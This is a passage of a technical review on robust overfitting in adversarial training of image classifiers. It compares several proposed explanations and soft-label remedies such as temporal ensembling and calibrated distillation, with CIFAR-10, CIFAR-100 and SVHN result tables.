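If the hardest images cause most of the robust overfitting, leaving out the last group should narrow the gap most. If the small-loss account is right, leaving out the middle group should help more, because those images spend more epochs at a small loss. If leaving out either group works no better than leaving out random images, then robust overfitting depends on how closely the network fits the training set as a whole, not on any particular group of images.

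## What explanations do not rest on label memorization?

At least five explanations of robust overfitting do not depend on unsuitable labels. The proposed causes are a learning rate that drops too far, the loss of features that several classes share, a badly chosen attack, abrupt gradients, and noise specific to each training image. Three of the five still involve memorization, but of image details, and the labels can be correct.

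### A game between the network and the attack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, describe adversarial training as a two-player game in which one algorithm changes the weights to lower the loss and the other changes the images to raise it. While the learning rate is high, the two stay balanced and robust accuracy stays roughly level. When the learning rate drops, the network can adjust more finely and starts to fit adversarial examples it used to misclassify.

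Their account of the harm depends on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the class of an unchanged image but that an attack can erase or reverse, such as a faint texture common in photographs of cats. Suppose an attack adds faint cat features to a training picture of a dog. The network classifies the picture as a cat before the drop, but afterwards it fits the label "dog" and so learns to count these cat features as evidence for "dog". A new picture of a cat already contains such features, so an attack only has to strengthen them to get the answer "dog", which is easier than adding the features of a dog.

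The team first tested whether adversarial examples contain features of the wrong class. They took examples that fooled a PGD-AT network, relabelled each with the network's wrong answer, and continued with ordinary training on them. The network reached over 55% accuracy on unchanged test images. With random labels instead, its accuracy fell to about 10%, so the wrong answers did correspond to features in the images.

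They then followed the adversarial examples that fooled the network at epoch 60. If the learning rate stayed at 0.1, the network still classified fewer than 25% of them correctly at epoch 150 or later. If the learning rate dropped, it classified most of them correctly, but this did not make it more robust on test images.

The game account also makes an unusual prediction about pairs of classes. If, for example, attacked training images of dogs are often classified as cats before the learning rate drops, attacked test images of cats should be classified as dogs more often afterwards. Wang and colleagues found this correlation, which kept rising after the drop and stayed near zero when the rate was not lowered. The errors also became more symmetric, with cats mistaken for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. A simpler process might produce both patterns, though. At a high learning rate, a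 network may favour some classes over others at any given epoch, and a lower rate could even out that bias.

Another of their tests supports the account less than it seems to. They added non-robust features to the training images and found that stronger features reduced test robustness more after the drop. But they made these features by lowering the adversarial loss, which strengthens the features of an image's own class. The test shows that non-robust features can reduce robustness, but not that the network learned to associate them with the wrong class.

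### Does the learning rate cause it?

In these experiments, robust overfitting began whenever the learning rate dropped and did not occur without a drop. But Rice and colleagues found it on SVHN before the first drop, and Chengyu Dong's team found it at a constant learning rate. Dong's team, unlike Wang's, used no weight decay, which may have let their network fit the training data more closely at the same learning rate. A drop in the learning rate is therefore not the only way for the network to gain an advantage over the attack.

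A stronger attack should restore the balance. When Wang and colleagues varied the training budget from 0 to 20/255, robust overfitting was worst at about 10/255 and milder at smaller and larger budgets. They explain that a weak attack adds few non-robust features, while a very strong one adds more than the network can fit. The one-hot hypothesis can also explain why overfitting is milder at large budgets, because a network must fit its adversarial examples to memorize their labels.

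Wang's team also raised the perturbation budget only after the learning rate dropped. Raising it from 8/255 to 16/255 cut the gap in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints from 6.1 points to 1.1 under AutoAttack. A larger budget should make one-hot labels less suitable for the attacked images, so this result is hard to reconcile with the view that the mismatch alone causes robust overfitting. However, natural accuracy at the best checkpoint fell from 83.5% to 69.5%.

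### ReBAT

The team's remedy, ReBalanced Adversarial Training (ReBAT), mainly holds the network back. The learning rate drops by a factor of only about 1.5 instead of 10. ReBAT also keeps a second copy of the network whose weights $\varphi$ are a running average of the trained weights $\theta$, and it trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x'), y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x') \,\|\, f_\varphi(x')\big).$$

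The second term keeps the network's predictions close to those of the averaged copy, which tends to have a flatter loss landscape. A variant, ReBAT++, also raises the training perturbation budget to 10/255 after the drop. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The last row shows results without the KL term, using only weight averaging and a learning rate that falls by a factor of 1.3.

| Method | ResNet-18, final natural accuracy | ResNet-18, AutoAttack, best | ResNet-18, AutoAttack, final | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack, best | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack, final |
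|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.67% | 47.51% | 42.31% | 51.94% | 45.87% |
| Weight averaging, usual drop | 84.94% | 49.89% | 43.83% | 52.65% | 46.34% |
| ReBAT | 81.91% | 51.13% | 51.22% | 54.78% | 54.80% |
| Weight averaging, small drop | 81.27% | 50.80% | 50.75% | Not tested | Not tested |

ReBAT removes the robust overfitting gap and beats the best PGD-AT checkpoint by about 3 points, but it loses some natural accuracy. Most of this effect comes from the smaller drop in learning rate. Combined with weight averaging, the smaller drop nearly removes the gap even without the KL term. When the learning rate fell by a factor of 4, a KL weight of 4 still left a gap of 2 points.

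This supports the claim that the learning rate matters, but it doesn't show what the network learns after a large drop in the rate. ReBAT's robust training accuracy was only about 65% at epoch 200, compared with more than 80% for PGD-AT, so ReBAT also memorizes less of everything, including one-hot labels.

Wang and colleagues object that memorization of random labels can't explain why adversarial training overfits and ordinary training hardly does. The one-hot hypothesis offers an explanation, that the labels suit the unchanged images but not the attacked ones. The two accounts are also more similar than the objection implies. Wang and colleagues call their own mechanism "false memorization" and say that soft labels help by correcting the target for an image that contains another class's features. But in their account, an attacked image doesn't have to look ambiguous to a person, because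 the label conflicts with features that only the network uses.

### Features that several classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* proposes that networks lose robustness when they stop using features that several classes share. For example, automobiles and trucks both have wheels, so a network can't use wheels to tell them apart, but wheels help it rule out the other eight classes in CIFAR-10.

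Early in training, features shared between classes reduce the loss on adversarial examples, so the network learns them along with features specific to one class. Later, shared features such as wheels make the loss harder to reduce further, because they raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, and training with one-hot labels penalizes any probability for "truck". The network then relies more on class-specific features, such as the shape of a car's roof, so an attack has fewer features to overcome.

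To measure this, the researchers use the network's last layer, which calculates each class's score as a weighted sum of features. For an attacked test image of class $i$, they list how much each feature contributes to the score for class $i$, and they average these lists over the class to get a vector $A_i$. The similarity of two classes is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and the class attribution similarity (CAS) adds up all the positive similarities:

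$$C_{ij} = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2 \|A_j\|_2}, \qquad \mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i \ne j} \max(C_{ij}, 0).$$

Suppose wheels, roof and cargo bed contribute 3, 2 and 0 to "automobile" and 3, 0 and 2 to "truck". The similarity is $9/13 \approx 0.69$. If the wheels contribute 1 to each class instead, the similarity falls to 0.20. With ten classes, CAS can be at most 90.

The table gives the results for CIFAR-10.

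| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, final | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% |

CAS rises and falls with robust accuracy, and both fall less from the best checkpoint to the final one at larger budgets. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is faint, the similarities hardly change. The same decline occurred on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with $\ell_2$ attacks and with a vision transformer. However, CAS isn't a measure of robustness in general. At 8/255, the final network has about half the CAS of the network at epoch 10, but its robust accuracy is 5.6 points higher.

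All of this evidence is correlational. A network that memorizes its training images might come to rely on class-specific details as a side effect, and according to the paper, memorization also occurs in the later stage. A better test would be to add a penalty that keeps CAS high after the learning rate drops, without softening the labels, and check whether robustness still falls.

### A model with three classes

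The paper also analyses a linear model with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. When a feature is present, its value is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and otherwise it is zero. The model gives weight $w_1$ to class-specific features and $w_2$ to shared ones, and an attack can change every value by up to $\epsilon$. The training loss is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, plus a penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. On average, it works out to

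$$-w_1(\mu - 2\epsilon) - w_2\Big(\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} - 2\epsilon\Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2).$$

The term $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ arises because an attack targets the stronger of the two rival classes. The image's class shares one feature with each rival, and the smaller of those two values limits how much shared features help. The weight on shared features therefore becomes zero once $\epsilon$ exceeds $\frac{1}{2}(\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi})$, while class-specific features keep a positive weight up to $\mu/2$. If $\mu = \sigma = 1$, the two limits are about 0.22 and 0.50. The paper also proves that increasing $w_2$ up to $w_1$ always raises the probability of a correct answer under attack, so training can discard features that would help.

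Label smoothing raises the limit for shared features, which is how the paper explains why soft labels help. The smoothed loss rewards giving the wrong classes some score, and on unchanged inputs only shared features provide that score. For example, a soft label that gives "truck" a small probability reduces the penalty for using wheels as a feature. In a test with soft labels from another trained network, CAS changed little between the best and final checkpoints.

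However, the model doesn't reproduce the change that the hypothesis describes, in which a network learns shared features and then drops them. When gradient descent starts from zero, each weight either rises steadily to its final value or stays at zero. A model trained with cross-entropy, whose gradients shrink as the fit improves, might show this change, but the theorems don't cover it.

### Should the attack and the network use the same loss?

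In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) attribute robust overfitting to the training objective. The aim is to reduce classification errors, but an error count changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so PGD-AT uses cross-entropy for both the network and the attack. Suitably scaled cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so training the network to lower it limits the error. But the attack tries to raise it, and raising an upper bound doesn't guarantee an error, so the attack may find a high loss without fooling the network.

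An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example. With ten classes, one allowed change to the input might give the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the rest 0.10 each. The network still answers correctly, with a loss of $-\ln 0.11 \approx 2.21$. Another allowed change might give the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The network is now wrong, but the loss is only $-\ln 0.49 \approx 0.71$. The attack picks the first change because its loss is higher.

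Robey and colleagues replace the attack's objective with the negative margin. If $z_j(x')$ is the network's score for class $j$ before conversion to probabilities, the attack looks for

$$\max_{j \ne y}\ \max_{x' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} \big(z_j(x') - z_y(x')\big).$$

If the result is positive, the attack has found an adversarial example. If the exact maximum is zero or less, none exists, apart from ties. Their method, Best Targeted Attack (BETA), runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the image with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10, this takes nine searches per image instead of one. Adversarial training with BETA (BETA-AT) then minimizes cross-entropy on the image BETA keeps.

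BETA works well as an attack. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's. The team also tested BETA as a training method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. In the table, APGD is the version of PGD that adapts its step size.

| Training method | PGD-10, best | PGD-10, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
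| PGD-AT | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES | 47.85% | 42.31% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 49.96% | 48.67% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA-AT almost removes the gap, and its best checkpoints are about as robust as those of PGD-AT. The size of the improvement is uncertain, however. The final PGD-AT network scored 42.62% under APGD but only 39.90% under PGD-10, which should be the weaker attack, so APGD missed some adversarial examples and may have missed some for BETA-AT too. The team did not report full AutoAttack results for these networks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument in a chapter based on the same paper, so it adds no independent test.

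Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artifact of the wrong loss. Cases with two classes contradict this. With two classes, cross-entropy is

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{z_j - z_y}\big),$$

where $j$ is the only wrong class. This rises whenever the margin $z_j - z_y$ rises, so both attacks have the same best solution and the objective has no flaw to correct. Donhauser and colleagues nevertheless found robust overfitting in two-class linear classifiers and in small networks that distinguish 1s from 3s.

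The argument also doesn't explain why robustness first rises and then falls, since cross-entropy is equally unsuitable for the attack throughout training. BETA-AT may help because examples from a better attack are harder to fit, as in the game account. Comparing BETA-AT with PGD-AT at equal robust training accuracy would show whether changing the loss has any further effect.

### Abrupt gradients and stability

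In *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022) start from the gradient jump of up to $2\epsilon K$ that Dong and colleagues used to explain why PGD-AT fails on random labels. They study how such jumps affect generalization using uniform stability, the principle that a model generalizes well if replacing one training example hardly changes it.

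Imagine two training runs on sets of $n$ examples that differ in a single example. At most steps, both runs draw the same example. If the loss is convex and smooth, and the step size $\alpha_t$ is small enough, such a step can't move the two sets of weights further apart. With an attack, the jump can push them apart by up to $2\epsilon K\alpha_t$. About once in $n$ steps, the runs draw the example that differs, which can add up to $2L\alpha_t$, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. Adding up the steps and converting the distance between the weights into a difference in loss gives

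$$\text{expected robust generalization gap} \le L\Big(2\epsilon K + \frac{2L}{n}\Big)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t,$$

where the gap is in loss, not accuracy.

Without an attack, only the term $2L/n$ remains, and it shrinks as the training set grows. The term $2\epsilon K$ grows with the budget and the length of training but doesn't depend on $n$, so in this bound more data can't remove it. The bound fits the observations that ordinary training overfits little and that early stopping helps. Imperfect attacks also add to the bound, so the theory predicts that weaker training attacks lead to worse generalization.

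The bound can't explain the timing of robust overfitting under the usual learning-rate schedule. With a rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for 50 and 0.001 for 50, the sum of the step sizes is proportional to $10 + 0.5 + 0.05$. About 95% of the bound's growth therefore occurs before the first drop in the learning rate, while most of the loss in robustness occurs after it. This doesn't contradict the bound, because an upper bound doesn't have to follow the true gap. The bound also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have, and it limits the robust generalization gap, not robust overfitting itself.

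In *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods for robustness, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a similar bound and also attribute robust overfitting partly to the extra term. Their term includes a constant that remains when the budget is zero, so it separates adversarial from ordinary training less clearly. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) avoids this problem with bounds that depend on the data distribution and cover ordinary training as the zero-budget case.

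A more direct test is to remove the abrupt changes. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) develops training algorithms that are uniformly stable even though the adversarial loss isn't smooth, and reports less robust overfitting in practice. This result supports the theory, but a smoother training procedure may also fit individual images less closely, so a fair test would again have to compare networks with the same robust training accuracy.

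### Learning the signal and memorizing the noise

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask why adversarially trained networks classify new images well until someone attacks them. They describe a simple classifier with this property. Let $g$ be a classifier that is accurate on unchanged images but easy to attack. For two classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$, define

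$$f(x) = \begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ lies within } \epsilon \text{ of training image } x_i,\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If images of different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, this classifier is perfectly robust on the training set. On new images it almost always uses $g$, so it is accurate without an attack but fails under one.

Li and Li prove that a ReLU network can approximate this classifier with about $Nd$ more parameters than $g$ needs, ignoring logarithmic factors, for $N$ training images in $d$ dimensions. They suggest that adversarial training ends in memorization because memorizing takes far fewer parameters than robustness on new images, which can require an exponentially large network in the worst case.

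Consider artificial images made of patches, where one patch contains a signal that indicates the class and the others contain noise. A two-layer convolutional network trained on these images provably goes through three stages. It learns the true signal, which is enough to classify unchanged images, but ends up robust on the training set by memorizing the noise in individual images. This probably happens because an attack can hide much of the signal, leaving the noise as the most reliable clue to a training image's label. Noise in one image doesn't help classify another, so the robustness doesn't carry over to the test set.

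This theory still involves memorization, and Li and Li call the end state "robust memorization." They distinguish their work from that of Dong and colleagues by stressing that accuracy on unchanged images stays high. The labels in their model are correct, so the model shows how a network could memorize without label noise. That agrees with the experiments in which shuffling the labels of unlearnable images made no difference to robust overfitting.

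The theory is better at explaining a wide robust generalization gap than a fall in robustness during training. The classifier $f$ starts from a $g$ that is already easy to attack, whereas the best PGD-AT checkpoint still classifies about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under attack. A full explanation would need to show why memorizing noise reduces robustness the network already has.

### Where the predictions differ

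All five explanations are consistent with little robust overfitting at small perturbation budgets. The effect of soft labels helps more in telling the explanations apart, because only the first two give a direct reason for soft labels to help. The predictions for more data are mostly untested inferences, which experiments with generated images could check. In the table, "inferred" marks a prediction that follows from the mechanism but that its proponents don't state.

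| Explanation | Small $\epsilon$ | More data | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game between network and attack | Little overfitting, because the attack adds few non-robust features | Less overfitting, because more images are harder to fit (inferred) | Less overfitting, because the target reflects the added features |
| Loss of shared features | Little overfitting, because the network keeps shared features | Less overfitting, because the training loss stays higher for longer (inferred) | Less overfitting, because shared features cost less |
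| Wrong loss for the attack | Little overfitting, because the attack has little influence (inferred) | No clear change, because the attack has the same flaw (inferred) | No direct benefit, because the attack has the same flaw (inferred) |
| Abrupt gradients | Smaller gap, because the extra term shrinks with $\epsilon$ | Partial improvement, because the extra term doesn't depend on $n$ | No direct prediction, unless they make the loss smoother (inferred) |
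| Signal and noise | Little overfitting, if the signal survives the attack (inferred) | Memorization needs more parameters, but still far fewer than robustness in the worst case | No direct prediction, because the labels are already correct (inferred) |

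## Do soft labels prevent robust overfitting?

Soft labels can almost eliminate robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 if they are soft for the right images. Several methods that derive labels from a network's own predictions cut the gap in robust accuracy between the best and final checkpoints from about 6 points to less than 1 under AutoAttack. They also raise the best checkpoint's robust accuracy by about 2 to 3 points. Smoothing every label by the same amount helps much less, and soft labels from an overconfident network can fail completely.

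### How temporal ensembling works

Dong and colleagues added temporal ensembling (TE) to PGD-AT and TRADES to keep networks from becoming too confident about hard images late in training. TE comes from semi-supervised learning, in which only some of the training data have labels.

For each training image $x_i$, TE keeps a running average $p_i$ of the network's predicted probabilities. Once per epoch, it adds the latest prediction for the unchanged image:

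$$p_i \leftarrow \eta\, p_i + (1 - \eta)\, f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \eta = 0.9.$$

The newest prediction counts for 10% of the average, and the last ten epochs together count for about 65%. TE then rescales the average so that its entries add up to 1. With $\hat{p}_i$ for the rescaled average, the PGD-AT objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x_i' \in \mathcal{S}(x_i)} \Big\{ \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i) + w\, \|f_\theta(x_i') - \hat{p}_i\|_2^2 \Big\}.$$

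The second term penalizes the network when its prediction for the adversarial example moves away from the average. The attack maximizes the whole expression, so it also favors changes that increase this distance.

The weight $w$ rises to 30 along a Gaussian curve. While $w$ is small, the network fits easy images much as it would in plain PGD-AT. The penalty matters most after the learning rate drops, when plain PGD-AT starts to fit the hard images. By then, the running average reflects how uncertain the network's predictions have been for each hard image.

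Suppose there are two classes and the running average for the labelled class is 0.6. If the network now gives that class probability $q$ under attack, the squared distance is $2(q - 0.6)^2$, and the penalized loss at full weight is

$$-\ln q + 60\,(q - 0.6)^2.$$

This loss is lowest at $q \approx 0.61$, whereas plain cross-entropy keeps falling until $q$ reaches 1. For an easy image with an average of 0.98, the loss is lowest at $q \approx 0.99$, so the penalty makes little difference.

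TE slows memorization but doesn't stop it, because the average follows the network's predictions. In the example, a prediction of 0.61 raises the average by about 0.001 in the next epoch. If the network always minimized the loss and predicted the same with and without an attack, the average would climb from 0.60 to about 0.72 over 100 epochs. The usual schedule has 100 epochs left after the first drop in the learning rate, so training ends long before the average gets close to 1.

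### Results with temporal ensembling

Dong and colleagues tested TE with ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and method | Best, without TE | Final, without TE | Best, with TE | Final, with TE | Gap in points, without and with TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 47.74% | 41.84% | 50.59% | 49.62% | 5.90 and 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (mean of three runs) | 48.86% | 46.73% | 49.40% | 48.77% | 2.13 and 0.63 |
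| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.61% | 23.40% | 25.27% | 24.55% | 1.21 and 0.72 |
| SVHN, PGD-AT | 46.61% | 38.24% | 51.44% | 50.61% | 8.37 and 0.83 |
| SVHN, TRADES | 40.36% | 38.88% | 51.45% | 50.16% | 1.48 and 1.29 |

On CIFAR-100, PGD-AT with TE finished at 25.34%, 0.96 points below its best checkpoint.

For PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the final network with TE is more robust than the best checkpoint without it, so TE does more than early stopping could. The team chose the best checkpoints by their PGD-10 accuracy on the test set, but the results for the final networks don't depend on that choice. The benefit is much larger than the variation between runs. Over three PGD-AT runs on CIFAR-10, TE reduced the average gap between the best and final checkpoints from 6.23 points to 1.01, with standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.03.

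With TRADES on SVHN, TE hardly changed the gap but raised robust accuracy by 11 points. Yet under PGD-10, the best checkpoints had almost the same robust accuracy with TE (59.81%) and without it (59.50%). PGD-10 must have greatly overestimated the robustness of the plain TRADES network, so most of the improvement is visible only under stronger attacks.

Adding TE to PGD-AT lowered final natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.93% to 82.69% on average. With TRADES, TE raised final natural accuracy from 82.70% to 83.89%.

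A larger network still overfitted noticeably with TE. The PGD-10 gap fell from 6.31 points to 2.67 with WRN-34-10, and from 5.50 to 0.77 with the older VGG-16. A network with more capacity may fit hard images more closely despite the penalty. TE also worked against $\ell_2$ attacks, reducing the PGD-10 gap for TRADES from 4.15 points to 0.29.

### Label smoothing, self-adaptive training, distillation and Co-teaching

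The Tsinghua team compared TE with four other methods, all combined with PGD-AT:

- Label smoothing softens every image's label by the same amount.
- Self-adaptive training uses a moving average of the network's predictions as the training label, where TE uses one in a penalty.
- Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, on the predictions of another, the teacher. The version in this comparison (KD-SWA) also averages the student's weights over the course of training.
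- Co-teaching trains two networks at once. Each selects examples for the other and leaves out those that seem to be mislabelled. The labels stay one-hot.

The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Final natural accuracy | PGD-10, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | AutoAttack gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.82% | 44.92% | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 |
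| Label smoothing | 85.16% | 48.90% | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 |
| Self-adaptive training | 81.86% | 53.31% | 50.21% | 49.73% | 0.48 |
| KD-SWA | 85.26% | 53.80% | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 |
| Co-teaching | 82.22% | 50.52% | 49.60% | 48.49% | 1.11 |
| TE | 82.79% | 54.83% | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 |

Dong and colleagues' conclusion that TE is more robust than the other methods holds under PGD-10, but self-adaptive training and KD-SWA score slightly higher under AutoAttack. These differences are about as large as the variation between TE runs, so the three are effectively tied. KD-SWA has the advantage of keeping natural accuracy as high as plain PGD-AT does, although the table doesn't show how much of its success comes from weight averaging.

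Label smoothing does worst because it softens every label by the same amount, however clear the image is. If the smoothed label gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the network still has to become very confident about a blurry cat that it can barely recognize. The same label also discourages certainty about a clear picture of a cat, where certainty does no harm.

Soft labels aren't necessary to reduce robust overfitting, since co-teaching reduces the gap to about 1 point with one-hot labels by leaving images out of training. Dong and colleagues attribute its lower robustness to the loss of training data.

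### Calibrated self-distillation

Distillation raises the question of how soft the labels should be. Chengyu Dong, Liu and Shang, who proposed the theory of label mismatch, set the softness automatically. In their method, KD-AT-Auto, the teacher is a network with the same architecture that has already gone through ordinary adversarial training. If $z_j$ is the teacher's score for class $j$ on an adversarial example $x'$ with label $y$, the student's training label gives class $j$ the probability

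$$\lambda\, \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}} + (1 - \lambda)\, \mathbf{1}[j = y].$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the teacher's probabilities. The mixing ratio $\lambda$ is the teacher's share of the label, and the rest comes from the original one-hot label (the last factor is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise).

Dong, Liu and Shang choose the $T$ and $\lambda$ that give the lowest cross-entropy loss on attacked validation images. The loss is high for labels that are wrong but too confident and for labels that are right but too cautious, so the best settings make the teacher's confidence match how often it is correct. On CIFAR-10, this gave $T = 1.47$ and $\lambda = 0.8$.

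They compared these settings with the fixed values $T = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ from earlier work. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 networks.

| Dataset | Training labels | Best | Final | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One-hot | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled, fixed settings | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Distilled, KD-AT-Auto | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
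| CIFAR-100 | One-hot | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Distilled, fixed settings | 25.77% | 23.58% | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Distilled, KD-AT-Auto | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | One-hot | 17.20% | 15.40% | 1.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Distilled, fixed settings | 17.86% | 17.18% | 0.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Distilled, KD-AT-Auto | 18.29% | 18.39% | −0.10 |

A two-class example suggests why the settings matter so much. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the fixed settings produce a label of 0.88 and the calibrated ones 0.85. If the teacher gets the image wrong and gives the correct class only 0.3, the labels are 0.70 and 0.49 respectively. Calibration mainly softens the labels of images that the teacher classifies poorly.

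Dong, Liu and Shang also prove that a suitable temperature or mixing ratio can bring the teacher's prediction closer to the true label distribution. But as stated, both theorems allow the distance to stay the same, so they already hold for $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, which leave the prediction unchanged. Their experiments are much better evidence. When they varied each setting by hand, the values that gave the lowest validation loss also best prevented robust overfitting.

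### Do soft labels only mask gradients?

Soft labels can make an attack less effective without making the network more robust. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the attack can no longer use the network's gradients to find adversarial examples that still exist.

Label smoothing has made networks appear more robust than they are in earlier work. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), a smoothing strength of 0.01 raised a network's accuracy under a single-step attack from 6.1% to 38.3%, although the network was trained only on unchanged CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that attacks using larger steps, restarts and different starting points could defeat the apparent defence. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) deliberately produced the same false appearance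 of robustness by combining label smoothing with single-step adversarial training and a larger random start.

Those experiments used ordinary or single-step training. For PGD-AT, AutoAttack is a good check for gradient masking because one of its four attacks needs no gradients. TE raised the final network's robust accuracy by 9.9 points under PGD-10 and 7.8 under AutoAttack, while label smoothing raised it by 4.0 and 2.6 points. Masking may explain about a fifth of TE's gain and a third of label smoothing's, but most of the improvement seems to be real.

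### Why a more robust teacher can make things worse

A teacher can have a different architecture from the student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Hongsin Lee and Hye Won Chung show that using a larger and more robust teacher can bring robust overfitting back. They trained students from two published teachers with each of five distillation methods and averaged the results.

| | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
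|---|---|---|
| Teacher's robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 66.10% | 57.71% |
| Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's final robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Student's fall from peak robust accuracy | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With ten classes it runs from 0, for complete certainty, to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when all classes are equally likely. An entropy of 0.059 corresponds roughly to a 99% probability on one class, so the confident teacher's soft labels were almost the same as hard labels.

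To find the unlearnable images, Lee and Chung trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, using six training methods with ten random seeds each, and used the checkpoint from each network's most robust epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 CIFAR-10 training images under PGD-10 and classified another 21,899 correctly.

In a further experiment, unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of a learnable training set. Both under PGD-AT and with a confident teacher, robust overfitting increased as the share of unlearnable images rose. With an uncertain teacher, test robustness stayed stable even at 20%. The robust training accuracy of the uncertain teacher's student levelled off below 100%, which suggests that the student did not fit the unlearnable images.

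Among 19 published robust networks used as teachers, those whose labels for hard images had higher entropy produced more robust students, while those with higher robust accuracy tended to produce less robust ones. The networks also differ in architecture and training data, so entropy may not be the cause. A better-controlled test used the best and final checkpoints from the same PGD-AT run as teachers. The best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in the student, and the final one made it worse. By the final epoch, the teacher has memorized hard images, so its labels for them are probably close to one-hot.

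A confident teacher acts like a one-hot label because the gradient for the labelled class's score is the student's probability for that class minus the teacher's. Suppose the student assigns probability 0.5 to each of two classes, one of them the label. If the teacher does the same, the gradient is zero and the student learns nothing from the image. If the teacher assigns the label a probability close to 1, the gradient is about −0.5, almost the same as with a one-hot label.

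Lee and Chung prove a consequence of this for a two-layer student network trained on artificial images. Each image contains random noise and one of two robust features, but the student can represent only one of the features. With one-hot labels or a confident teacher, the student learns that feature, then memorizes the noise in at least one image with the other feature. An attacker can exploit this memorized noise on new images, which raises robust test error to about 50%, no better than guessing. With an uncertain teacher, the error approaches zero, even if the student trains for longer than it takes to memorize noise in the other cases.

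The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the student cannot learn some images. It also applies only when the number of these unlearnable images is at most on the order of the logarithm of the input dimension, whereas ResNet-18 had thousands.

Real networks behave similarly. Between the best and final checkpoints of PGD-AT, 10.2% of CIFAR-10 test images lost their robustness under PGD-20 and 3.3% gained it. Without an attack, the final network still correctly classified over 95% of the images that had lost robustness.

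In an earlier paper, *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), Lee and Chung attribute the problem to variance, meaning that overconfident soft labels make the student's predictions under attack depend more on the particular training examples. As a remedy, they weight each training image separately.

### Smoothing only the hard images

If confident targets are harmful mainly on hard images, label smoothing should help most on those images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* tested this by smoothing the labels of only part of the CIFAR-10 training set, with a smoothing factor of 0.9. Robust accuracy rose when the smoothed labels belonged to hard images and fell when they belonged to easy ones.

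Deleting the 10,000 hardest images also helped, raising robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, but it lowered natural accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Smoothing gave a similar gain in robustness with only a slight loss of natural accuracy. The benefit of both methods depends on the cutoff between hard and easy images, and the best cutoff changes with the perturbation budget.

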